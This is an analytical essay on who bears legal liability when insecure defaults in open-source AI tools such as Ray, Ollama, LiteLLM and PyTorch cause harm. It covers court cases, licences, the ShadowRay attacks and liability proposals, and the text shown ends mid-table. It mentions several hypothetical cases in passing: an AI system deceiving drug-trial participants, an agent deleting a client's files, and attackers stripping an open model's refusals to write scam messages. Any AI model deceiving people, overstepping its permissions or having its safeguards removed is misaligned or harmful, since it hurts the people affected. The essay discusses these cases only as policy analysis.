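In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. The claimant's son had been murdered, allegedly by a man released after the algorithm assessed him. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. A foundation had developed the algorithm, so anyone who gives a model away could cite the decision in their defense.

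A federal judge in Florida took a different approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where a mother sued over a commercial chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way for users to exclude indecent content. Both are missing features, like the login that Ollama lacks. The judge also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, which suggests that a model's developer might be liable for harm from someone else's app.

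The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's account is true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

The argument doesn't arise for cars, which are plainly products. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. It found the driver, who had looked away from the road to find a dropped phone, two-thirds responsible. The claimants argued, among other things, that Tesla shouldn't have let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. A company that makes an operator's mistake possible can therefore still be held partly responsible, even when the mistake is obvious.

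### Financial losses and other people's crimes

Even a careless maker may owe nothing if the only loss is money. Under the "economic loss rule", American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. If a stranger runs up the bill on an unsecured server, the owner would have to rely on the software's licence, and open-source licences typically disclaim liability. States recognise various exceptions, and courts differ on whether deleted data count as damaged property. Claims for physical injury are much easier to bring under tort law.

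A defendant will also blame the intruder. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime, but they can do so where the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A missing login fits this exception well, because the purpose of a login is to keep intruders out. A claim is weaker if it comes from a third organisation that the intruder used the server to attack. That organisation has no connection with the software's maker and may struggle to show that the maker owed it any duty.

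It is even harder to hold a developer liable when the person who downloaded the model misuses it deliberately. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the group responsible use services that were open to everyone. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court drew on general principles about helping wrongdoers, so a developer that releases a general-purpose model would probably cite it. The ruling would be a much weaker defense for someone who removes a model's refusals and advertises the modified model to fraudsters.

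Hubs may also have a defence under Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it protects a hub from claims about a harmful model or a file that runs code.

### Who can be liable

The table gives the likeliest position of each party when a default causes harm. One organisation can appear in several rows.

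| Party | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Usually exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act and the new product liability rules if the software is open source and non-commercial | Negligence is possible but hard to prove; strict product liability is unlikely |
| Company that maintains a project | A manufacturer if it supplies the software commercially; otherwise often a steward, with no fines and no duty to ship secure defaults | FTC action, negligence, and product liability if the court treats the software as a product |
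| Hub | Hosting alone creates few duties; commercial supply creates more | Possible claims over its own conduct; Section 230 may block claims over users' files |
| Integrator | Responsible for its whole commercial product, including free components | FTC action, negligence, product liability and claims under its own contracts |
| Operator | Responsible under the GDPR for personal data it controls, and under national law for its own carelessness | Negligence towards others; often left with its own financial losses |

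In the EU, the integrator is the party least able to pass responsibility to someone else. The laptop user who installed Ollama and OpenCode has no integrator, and their chance of compensation for deleted family photos would depend largely on whether a court considered either tool commercial.

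## Why do open-source developers say the user is responsible?

Many open-source developers would think it fair if the laptop user got no compensation for the deleted photos. They gave the software away, told everyone to use it at their own risk and had no say in where it would run.

### What "as is" covers

Ollama uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice with it. The licence provides the software "as is" and excludes both warranties and liability.

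A warranty is a promise about quality. American law adds some warranties to a sale even if the seller never made them, such as a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Sellers can usually exclude these warranties with conspicuous wording, which is why licences tend to print the disclaimer in capitals. The exclusion of liability goes further and is meant to prevent claims for damages, including claims that the developers were careless.

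The Apache licence, another common one, has similar clauses and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software suits their purpose. But its exclusion of liability doesn't apply where the law requires otherwise, for example after deliberate or grossly negligent acts. The licence also lets a company sell its own warranty or support for the same code, so the company can promise a secure product only to paying customers.

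These clauses can bind only people who accept the licence. A patient whose records leak from a clinic's model server never accepted it, and neither did the regulators who pursued FrostWire over a free app. Where the EU's new product liability rules apply, the clauses don't protect the manufacturer. They matter most in disputes between a maintainer and an operator over money or business data.

A general disclaimer is weak evidence that an operator knowingly accepted a particular risk. The MIT licence is the same whether or not a program has a login, so an operator wouldn't learn from it that Ollama has no login.

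### Gifts and control

Open-source developers give up control over how people use their work. The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use. A maintainer who doesn't want hospitals to run an experimental tool can advise them against it, but can't forbid it in the licence and still call the tool open source.

One argument for holding the user responsible is that open-source code is a gift. A car maker can include the cost of accidents in its prices, buy insurance and recall a faulty model. A volunteer who publishes code receives no payment from its users, has no contract with them and often doesn't know who they are. The code might go from ten users to a million without the volunteer agreeing to anything. If the volunteer had to compensate all of them for any harm, publishing a weekend project could lead to bankruptcy.

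This is a strong argument against making an unpaid volunteer pay damages, but a weaker one for shipping an unsafe default, because the volunteer controls the default. Turning on a login by default doesn't conflict with the freedom to use software for any purpose, because anyone can turn it off.

Developers who give away a model or tool still have some obligations to its users. Someone who gives away a ladder doesn't have to test it for every job, but should mention a cracked rung. Open-source projects usually disclose known flaws in their documentation.

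### One default for a laboratory and a public cloud

The practical argument is that a maintainer can't know what protection each operator needs. Jay Faulkner, who helps handle security flaws for the cloud software OpenStack, makes this argument in Superuser (2026), the OpenInfra community's publication. His example is Ironic, a program for setting up physical servers. A public cloud running Ironic needs logins, encryption and barriers between customers, but a laboratory with one administrator and an isolated network may need none of these.

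Faulkner argues that if Ironic accepted only the strictest configuration, its maintainers would be deciding about risk on behalf of people they know nothing about. Users would find the software harder to use and learn to work around its protections. This worry is realistic because programmers in the cryptography experiment lost most of a safe library's advantage when their task fell outside its simple layer.

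*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide by Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), gives a related reason for leaving the judgement to operators. The same flaw can be trivial on one network and disastrous on another, and outsiders don't know how an organisation has configured a program, what other protections it has or what data an intruder could reach.

Faulkner still wants projects to ship reasonable, secure defaults for common cases, allow insecure configurations only when operators choose them, and document what each component trusts. He thinks operators should then read the documentation, choose deliberately and take responsibility for the outcome.

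Under this division of work, an operator who turned off a login after a clear warning would have little to complain about, but they would have a better complaint if the software had never had a login, because they would not have made that choice. Faulkner's position is therefore more demanding than "as is", and a well-known AI project fell short of it for years.

### Ray and the missing login

Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python and AI work across a cluster of machines. A company might use it to train a model too large for one computer. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, also sells a hosted version.

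Anyone who can send jobs to a Ray cluster can run code on it, because that is Ray's purpose. According to Ray's *Security* page, isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Whoever provides the machines is responsible for keeping the network controlled, and the developers who use them are responsible for running only trusted code. For years Ray had no built-in login, on the assumption that everyone who could reach the cluster was already trusted.

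In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, the lack of a login, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the main public catalogue of software flaws. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that a flaw has to give an attacker some ability they didn't already have. Ray already lets anyone who can reach its dashboard, a web page for managing the cluster, run code, so Anyscale concluded that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

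Anyscale also feared that people would trust a login too much and neglect the network protections that mattered more. The organ donation studies suggest this sort of reaction is possible, though nobody had measured it among Ray's users. Anyscale conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of protection.

Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, suggested that Ray could have blocked connections from outside its immediate part of the network by default, unless the operator allowed them. This would not have required a login, and it would have built Anyscale's assumption about trusted networks into the software.

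### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the clusters also exposed database passwords and keys to accounts with OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. The oldest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, before anyone had published the flaw, so publishing it can't have started the campaign.

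The scale is less certain. Oligo reported both thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, each containing many machines. In the same month, Censys' *March 28, 2024* (2024) reported only 315 exposed hosts worldwide. The figures could be compatible if Oligo counted every machine in a cluster and Censys counted only the one with the dashboard. Oligo also valued the potentially compromised machines and computing power at almost a billion dollars, but that isn't an estimate of the victims' losses.

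*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's own scheduling tools to spread from machine to machine and shut down rival criminals' mining programs. Ray worked as its developers had intended, so the attackers didn't need a programming error. When GitLab removed the account that distributed their malware, they moved to GitHub within days.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, some of them decoys. They call this a tenfold increase but also say the number rose from a few thousand, which would be a much larger increase. A June 2026 OWASP conference talk (OWASP, 2026) still used the 230,000 figure and described the campaign as active and growing.

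### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), still marks it as "Disputed". The label does not indicate which side is right, but Oligo Security found that many scanning tools ignored disputed entries and that Google's database of open-source flaws had left this one out. Security teams that relied on those tools got no alert. Google has since added the flaw to its database, though for a long time there was no fixed version to install.

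Ray 2.52, released in November 2025, added an optional login. Within days, the security firm VulnCheck registered a new flaw, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, because the login was off by default. The entry was withdrawn from the catalogue in early December because, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the older, disputed entry.

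Judging software by its maker's security model prevents researchers from registering every missing feature as a flaw. Otherwise, maintainers would spend their time answering these reports. But the rule favours makers who promise less. LiteLLM's policy on setup mistakes and Google's refusal to treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary similarly narrow what users can report as a flaw, without changing the risk to operators.

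### A login in stages

Ray's new login uses a token, a secret that every machine in the cluster shares. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) of Anyscale called the login "opt-out", but it was opt-in because operators had to switch it on. Ray's documentation describes the later changes.

| Ray version | What happens if the operator chooses nothing |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No built-in login exists |
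| 2.52 | The login is available but off |
| 2.59 | The login is on when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine. A cluster started by hand uses it only if a token already exists, and otherwise shows a warning |
| 2.61 | The login is on for all clusters |

In late November 2026, the newest version on Ray's download page was 2.60.1. It could still start a multi-machine cluster without a login, three years after Anyscale promised one, though it now showed the operator a warning.

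Some of the delay is understandable. From version 2.61 on, every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it will need the same token, so clusters will stop working if operators upgrade without distributing it. Oligo Security reports that Anyscale had postponed the login partly because it was complex and might break existing set-ups. But these difficulties don't explain why Anyscale waited until 2.59 to add the warning, since the warning doesn't break anything.

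Anyscale was also right that a login has limits, since Ray's tokens don't expire and an eavesdropper could read one on an unencrypted connection. But the ShadowRay attackers sent jobs to clusters that accepted them from anybody, and requiring a token would have prevented that.

Even a developer's own computer was less trustworthy than Ray's design assumed. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes another flaw, fixed in version 2.52, that let a malicious website or advertisement reach Ray through the developer's browser and run code, even if the developer hadn't opened Ray to the internet. CISA reported in August 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

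### Is documentation enough of a warning?

Ray's security page warns that anybody who can reach certain services can run code on the cluster, and tells readers to be "extremely careful" about access. This warning is adequate if a warning only has to be accurate and public.

Other pages of the documentation made the warning easier to miss. A 2024 version of Ray's dashboard guide gives the local address 127.0.0.1 as the default, but its Docker example uses 0.0.0.0, which opens the dashboard to the network. Oligo Security also found 0.0.0.0 in the official instructions for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. This setting isn't necessarily dangerous behind a firewall, and containers often need it to be reachable. But someone following the installation guide could expose the dashboard to the network without seeing the security page.

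Oligo also asked industry experts about Ray and found that they didn't know about the service that accepts jobs or the disputed flaw. Oligo doesn't say how many experts it asked, so this is anecdotal, but it fits the evidence from Docker and Ollama.

Users who know about a danger can't always protect themselves from it. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a post on Ray's user forum, someone running a small cluster had realized that any computer able to reach it could run code there. A firewall might have helped, but setting one up required administrator rights the user didn't have. According to the documentation, whoever provided the machines was responsible for protecting this user, but no software setting ensured that anyone had done so.

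Some operators probably read the warning and followed it, so scans would miss their clusters. But after the first ShadowRay reports, Anyscale could no longer reasonably assume its documentation was reaching everyone who needed it.

Warnings work better when they appear where people choose a setting. Superuser's article suggests explaining each option's security effect in the example configuration files. Faulkner adds that people now have language models read documentation for them, and a model won't fill in the unwritten assumptions that an experienced administrator would. An explicit comment next to a setting would help both people and models.

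Aniszczyk and colleagues also want projects to document forbidden configurations, partly so that maintainers can cite the documentation when they reject a report. This is a sensible way to save time, but a sentence that justifies closing a researcher's report may be a poor warning to an operator who never reads it.

### When the giver also sells the product

The gift argument applies less well to Anyscale than to a volunteer. In its March 2024 response to the attacks, Anyscale said that the clusters it hosted for customers were unaffected because they had authentication enabled. It gave users of the free version a tool to check whether their clusters had open ports, but said that a cluster could still be open even if the tool found none.

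The difference shows that Anyscale considered authentication worthwhile when it was responsible for running the clusters. Charging for a safer service isn't wrong, and there is no evidence that Anyscale held back a login to win customers. A login is also easier to add to a hosted service, where the company controls the machines and accounts, than to software that has to work on everybody else's network.

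Free users are also useful to a company like Anyscale. Some may become paying customers, and wide use makes the software more attractive to others. Anyscale's 2023 post defending the missing login ended with an invitation to try its paid platform. Ollama is in a similar position because it sells access to cloud models.

The gift argument still partly applies to such companies. They can't see how free users set up their networks, and it would be harsh to hold them responsible for every operator's mistake. But they have staff, income and customers who benefit from the same fixes, so they can't use a volunteer's lack of time as a reason to keep a dangerous default. Outside contributors to the same project may still be volunteers, and the company's income doesn't make them more responsible.

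A project's ownership can also change. Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025 (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, 2025). A foundation that hosts a project may have less money than the company whose engineers do much of the work, so looking only at formal ownership could miss the party best able to fix the project.

Companies that build products on open-source tools can add protective defaults before the tools' original developers do. For example, version 3.0 of Red Hat's commercial platform, OpenShift AI, applies Ray's recommended network protections by default. This partly supports the view that users such as Red Hat should be responsible for security, since Red Hat knows more about its own platform than Ray's developers could. However, Red Hat's defaults don't protect people who install Ray themselves.

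### Would liability drive contributors away?

Developers often warn that legal liability would make people stop publishing code. Surveys at least show that many maintainers have little financial support. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to meet security standards its business customers wanted, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024 and found that about 60% were unpaid and about 60% had quit or considered quitting a project. Tidelift had a commercial interest in showing that maintainers need money, and people with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

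The workload has probably grown since then. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe maintainers receiving a flood of AI-generated security reports, with up to a dozen people reporting the same problem at about the same time. The reports improved in 2026, but someone still has to check each one.

Given these pressures, a threat of lawsuits could plausibly push some volunteers out. It's unclear how many would leave, because being tired and unpaid is different from facing a legal claim. Tidelift also found that paid maintainers were more likely to follow important security practices. Paying maintainers may therefore improve defaults more than threatening them would, although projects that attract money could be better run to begin with.

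The clearest test of developers' political influence was the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. The draft excluded open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but developers feared that paid support or other income would bring a project under its rules. In April 2023 organisations including the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative warned in an open letter that the Act could discourage open-source development. The Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python language, argued that it could become financially liable for companies' products that contained Python, even though it earned nothing from them.

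Lawmakers changed the text before adopting it in 2024, narrowing what counts as commercial and creating a category with lighter obligations, the open-source steward. The campaign shows that experienced organisations took the threat seriously and persuaded legislators to do the same, but their prediction was never tested because the draft they feared didn't become law.

The final Act doesn't provide a measurement either, because its main requirements don't apply until December 2027 and exempt most of the people who might have left. A better test would compare projects that have the manufacturer's duties with similar ones that don't, before and after that date, and count how many contributors leave and how many projects stop offering their software in Europe.

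## How would the main liability proposals divide responsibility?

Few of the people proposing new liability rules for software or AI had default settings in mind. Their proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same cases, so here are four based on events described earlier:

- Example key: a company leaves "sk-1234" as the administrator's key on its public LiteLLM gateway, and a stranger runs up its bill for AI models.
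- Cluster without a login: intruders get into a company's Ray cluster and copy its customers' records.
- Model file: someone opens a stranger's file with PyTorch's old default, and code in the file wipes their disk.
- Altered model: a fraudster uses an open model without its refusals to write scam messages, and a retired teacher loses their savings.

The first three are accidents and the fourth is deliberate misuse. In each case the attacker or fraudster owes compensation, but victims can rarely find them. The proposals differ over who else should pay.

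### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Many legal scholars begin by asking who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, who developed the idea in 1970, called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm would.

Courts sometimes ask a similar question when a product contains another company's component. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) cites a test from *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), which weighs the custom of the trade, each company's expertise and who could most practically have added the missing safety feature. Ford had made only the cab and chassis of a garbage truck, and the court decided it wasn't responsible for the truck's missing reversing alarm.

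The makers of Ollama and Ray could argue that they also supply products for others to finish, but a maintainer can write a login once for everyone, whereas somebody has to fit an alarm to each truck.

Learned Hand's comparison of a precaution's burden (B) with the expected loss (PL) can quantify this difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 operators run a tool with no login, and each has a 2% chance of a break-in costing $4,000. The expected loss is $80 per operator, or $400,000 in total.

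An operator can add a login by putting other software in front of the tool, which takes two hours at $50 an hour. Or the maintainer can build in a login for $20,000, after which each operator spends 15 minutes ($12.50) adapting their own programs. In this example, either method stops every break-in.

| Precaution | Burden (B) | Expected loss (PL) | Is it due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator adds a login | $100 | $80 | No |
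| All 5,000 operators add one | $500,000 | $400,000 | No |
| The maintainer builds one in | $82,500 | $400,000 | Yes |

In this example, the maintainer is careless but the operators are not. That result depends heavily on how much the change disrupts existing programs. If adapting cost each operator more than $76, the maintainer's fix would not be worthwhile either. Nobody measured that cost for PyTorch's change, so a court would have to estimate it.

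The formula also doesn't determine who should pay for the fix. The maintainer spends $20,000 and the operators benefit, although $4 from each operator would cover the work. Unlike a company, a volunteer maintainer can't recover the money through prices.

In *Tort Liability for Software Developers*, Beard, Ford and colleagues argue that liability should fall on everyone who controls part of the risk. They think strict liability, which applies however careful the maker was, suits some software but not programs that customers must actively choose, run and maintain. Most model servers are in the second group. An operator who ignored the instruction to replace "sk-1234" controlled part of the risk and should probably bear some of the loss.

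Asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost is less helpful in the case of the altered model. The fraudster could have prevented it at no cost by not committing fraud, but had no wish to. It is more useful to ask whether anyone else could have made the fraud much harder at a reasonable cost.

### Strict liability for AI developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants AI developers to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost. Negligence law requires them only to follow established safety practices, whereas strict liability would also give them a reason to look for better ones. Under strict liability, courts also wouldn't have to decide what a careful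 AI developer would have done.

Ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the company. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Split among the participants, this would add $20 million to each person's damages. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities.

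Weil's reasons for strict liability apply less well to defaults. Weil explains in a summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that negligence is hard to prove because the injured person must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. That is a serious problem when a model misbehaves in a way nobody knows how to prevent, but a much smaller one when the software lacks a login or has a safer setting that its maker left off.

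A bill introduced in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), follows much of this approach. It would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system does something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. Weil supported an earlier version, according to a press release from the Rhode Island General Assembly. The 2026 bill has two large exceptions:

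- The developer isn't liable if the harmful conduct was intended by the user, or resulted from the user's negligence.
- The same applies if the intention or negligence was that of an intermediary who "fine-tuned, scaffolded, or otherwise modified" the system.

Under these exceptions, careless defaults in an agent tool could, oddly, help the model's developer avoid liability. Suppose an agent running under OpenCode's permissive defaults deletes files belonging to its user's client. The bill makes the company that trained the model liable, unless the deletion resulted from negligence by the user or an intermediary. OpenCode would probably count as an intermediary because it supplies the "scaffolding" that lets the model act. The more careless OpenCode's default was, the stronger the model developer's defence would be. If that defence succeeded, the client would have to sue OpenCode's maintainers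 under ordinary law.

The bill would not help with any of the four cases, because in the first three the harm doesn't come from an AI system's conduct, and in the fourth the user intended the harm. BillTrack50 reports that in March a committee recommended holding a bill with the same provisions for further study. A narrower New York bill would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the models, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

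Weil's own view of open models goes further than the Rhode Island bill. If Meta released Llama 4 openly and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, Weil thinks Meta "could plausibly be held liable". But Weil accepts that no court would hold Meta liable for indirect effects, such as rivals taking more risks because the release helped Chinese companies catch up, so he suggests that open releases may need direct regulation.

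### Negligence and the customs of programmers

Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, proposes holding open-source maintainers and contributors to some form of negligence standard. The proposal is unusual. The Atlantic Council's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveyed the legal literature and, as Choi notes, found no article that endorsed including open-source developers in a liability system.

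Choi compares free code with donated food and blood. Legislators wanted to encourage these gifts, so they protected donors and blood banks from strict liability, but they didn't give them complete immunity. A blood bank, for example, can still be liable for negligence. Choi sees no reason to treat donated code more generously.

Negligence comes in several versions. Under ordinary negligence, a jury decides what care was reasonable. Under professional negligence, the jury asks what competent people in the field normally do. Choi thinks the professional version may suit software better because experts disagree about how to write good software, and a jury is poorly placed to settle that disagreement. Gross negligence would cover only obvious bad practice, and some read the law on food donors as setting this standard.

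A serious drawback of the professional version is that a whole field can share an unsafe default. Blood banking had this problem. Choi cites evidence that a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma existed in the late 1960s but wasn't common until the early 1980s. Some courts eventually let juries find that the customary practice was careless.

PyTorch's developers could have defended their old default as normal practice, since none of the libraries that Trail of Bits inspected restricted pickle files. Ray's developers could have pointed to other AI tools without a login. A standard based on custom therefore works best against a maker whose default is worse than everyone else's, and is weakest against the most common unsafe defaults. The standard can still become stricter as custom changes. Now that PyTorch loads files in restricted mode by default, developers of other libraries would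 find it harder to defend switching the restriction off for strangers' files.

Choi would protect academic code from liability, preferably if researchers publish it on a separate site not meant for everyday use. A researcher who studies a model's refusals by removing them, then uploads the result to an ordinary hub, would get little protection, since anyone could run it there.

### A minimum standard and a safe harbour

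Jim Dempsey, a law lecturer at Berkeley, argues in *Standards for Software Liability* that the question "How buggy is too buggy?" can't be answered from existing guidance, because that guidance describes how to develop software and not how safe the finished product must be. He would set a floor, a list of faults that make a product's maker liable. For other faults, a maker that had followed good development practices could claim a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability.

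For the floor, Dempsey draws on a list of common software weaknesses that MITRE, a non-profit organisation, keeps under a US government contract. The list includes default passwords, missing logins for important functions and unsafe loading of untrusted data. If the floor covered all of these, it could apply to the first three cases.

A similar but narrower proposal in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, would impose automatic liability for defined "worst practices", such as an administrator account with a built-in password that nobody can change. That description would fit some of the recorders and cameras that Mirai hijacked, but not LiteLLM's example key, because the operator can replace it.

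A floor suits defaults because outsiders can check them. An inspector can install a program by following its official guide, then try to connect from another machine without a password. The inspector doesn't need to examine how the developers worked or what they knew. The developers can run the same test before release.

A floor suits trained refusals poorly because there is no agreed minimum for how long a model's refusals should withstand an attacker who has the weights, and the list for ordinary software contains nothing comparable. A floor could require developers to include and test refusals, but the fraudster in the fourth case could still remove them.

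### Integrators and hubs

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to improve cyber defence, recommended making the "final goods assembler" liable for damage from attacks that used known software flaws it had not fixed. Choi explains that the assembler is the company that agrees the licence with the user and is most responsible for putting the product on the market.

The Biden administration took up the general idea in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which criticised companies for shipping products with insecure defaults, according to Lawfare. The strategy also said that responsibility shouldn't fall on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. In *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2025) argued that better software security would serve the Trump administration's goals too.

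An integrator has income and a contract with its customer, and it can change settings before it ships a product, as Red Hat did with Ray. But most people who run Ollama or Ray themselves have no integrator.

The term "known flaws" is also open to dispute. LiteLLM treated a missing key as a setup mistake, and Anyscale denied that Ray's missing login was a vulnerability. An integrator could therefore argue that it had nothing to repair. A rule for integrators would have to mention unsafe defaults explicitly, as the 2023 strategy did.

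Choi objects that integrators can't inspect everything they use, and that a component's maintainers often understand it best. A component's maker can also be liable under American product liability law if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product.

Choi would also give duties to code-hosting sites, which Choi calls "code banks". Large sites could check users' identities, scan projects for flaws and warn when a project may be abandoned. According to studies Choi cites, more than 60% of projects have only one or two developers, and about 18% stop receiving maintenance in a given year.

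A hub is well placed to help with malicious model files because it can scan each file once for everyone who downloads it. It can do much less about a missing login, which becomes dangerous only on certain networks. A hub could remove altered models after a complaint, starting with those from the few accounts that supply most of the downloads, though other sites could still host them.

### The AI LEAD Act and open models

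The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue the developer of an AI system over a careless design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about the product. It would also impose strict liability for a system that is unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in foreseeable ways.

The bill has no exception for open-source software or for volunteers. It defines an AI system broadly, as software that makes or "facilitates" predictions, decisions or actions by computational methods. A gateway such as LiteLLM might therefore count, and possibly Ray or PyTorch. Terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which would threaten the usual "as is" clause.

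Under the bill, as in many states today, most design claims would require proof of a reasonable alternative, and a safer setting often qualifies as one. The section on who can sue lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, but not companies. Customers whose records leaked from the Ray cluster could therefore sue, but the company that left "sk-1234" in place might not be able to, even though the bill counts financial loss as harm.

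Developers of open models may struggle to use one defence to strict liability, which applies when a "substantial modification" was the only cause of the harm. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. An open licence authorises people to change the model, and OpenAI anticipated in its model card that attackers would remove gpt-oss's refusals. The developer of an open model could therefore lose the defence because it disclosed the risk.

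The claimant would still have to prove that the original model was defective. In a case involving biological weapons, the claimant might argue that the developer should have filtered the training data. It is hard to think of an equivalent argument for the scam messages, because a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a fraudulent one.

Under the bill, a user of an AI system, or "deployer", who substantially modifies or intentionally misuses it is liable as if they were its developer. That covers the fraudster, but it might not cover the person who removed the refusals and only uploaded the result, particularly if a court decided that the removal wasn't a "substantial modification". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) could avoid some of this trouble. Its synopsis describes a test of whether the deployer made a "material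 and substantial change" and doesn't mention what the developer expected.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other disasters, including those caused by most altered copies of their models. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Someone else who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the new version only if they spent more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations on it.

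Removing refusals costs far less than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for copies without them. The bill did allow for developers losing control of open models, since it required them to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the size and cost of models and not on how people used them. The bill wouldn't have applied to any of the four cases, because none involves a disaster on the scale it covered.

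### Bills in 2026 and the fight over state law

Congress may stop states from passing their own liability rules before many of them do so. Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would pre-empt state laws for three years.

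In September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The bill would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that nobody had published a text of the bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

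The AI LEAD Act would leave states more freedom. It would override only conflicting state laws and let states adopt stronger protections. Later in 2026, a House Democrat circulated another draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Some bills would instead limit liability. OpenAI supported a state bill that would do so for catastrophic harm and would cease to apply if Congress passed an overlapping law, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The company argued against a patchwork of state rules.

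The Senate proposal concerns the most advanced models, so it would do nothing directly about a small tool with an unsafe default. But if its pre-emption clause overrode state liability law for AI in general, someone harmed by an agent or a model server could lose an existing claim without gaining a new one. Whether it would do so depends on wording that the negotiators haven't released.

### Buying rules and money for maintainers

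A government can also encourage safer defaults through what it buys. The US government has required its suppliers to state that they follow certain secure development practices for software developed after 14 September 2022. Suppliers that make false statements can lose contracts or face large penalties.

The official three-page form, by Choi's account, covers secure working environments, trusted sources of code, records of where code came from and automated scans for flaws. None of these is a secure default, so a supplier could sign the form truthfully and still deliver a model server with no login. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed stricter requirements that its predecessor had added. A better contract would name the protections that must be switched on when the product arrives.

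Funding deals with the problem in the illustration, where the maintainer pays $20,000 for a fix that mainly helps other people. Paying maintainers may also improve their security practices, as Tidelift's survey suggested. A funder could require a protective default as a condition of the grant. Neither a grant nor a purchasing rule compensates people who are still harmed.

### The four cases compared

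The table shows who, besides the attacker or fraudster, would probably pay under each proposal. Each proposal is assumed to cover open-source maintainers unless its text indicates otherwise.

| Proposal | Example key | Cluster without a login | Model file | Altered model | Who gains a reason to change a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
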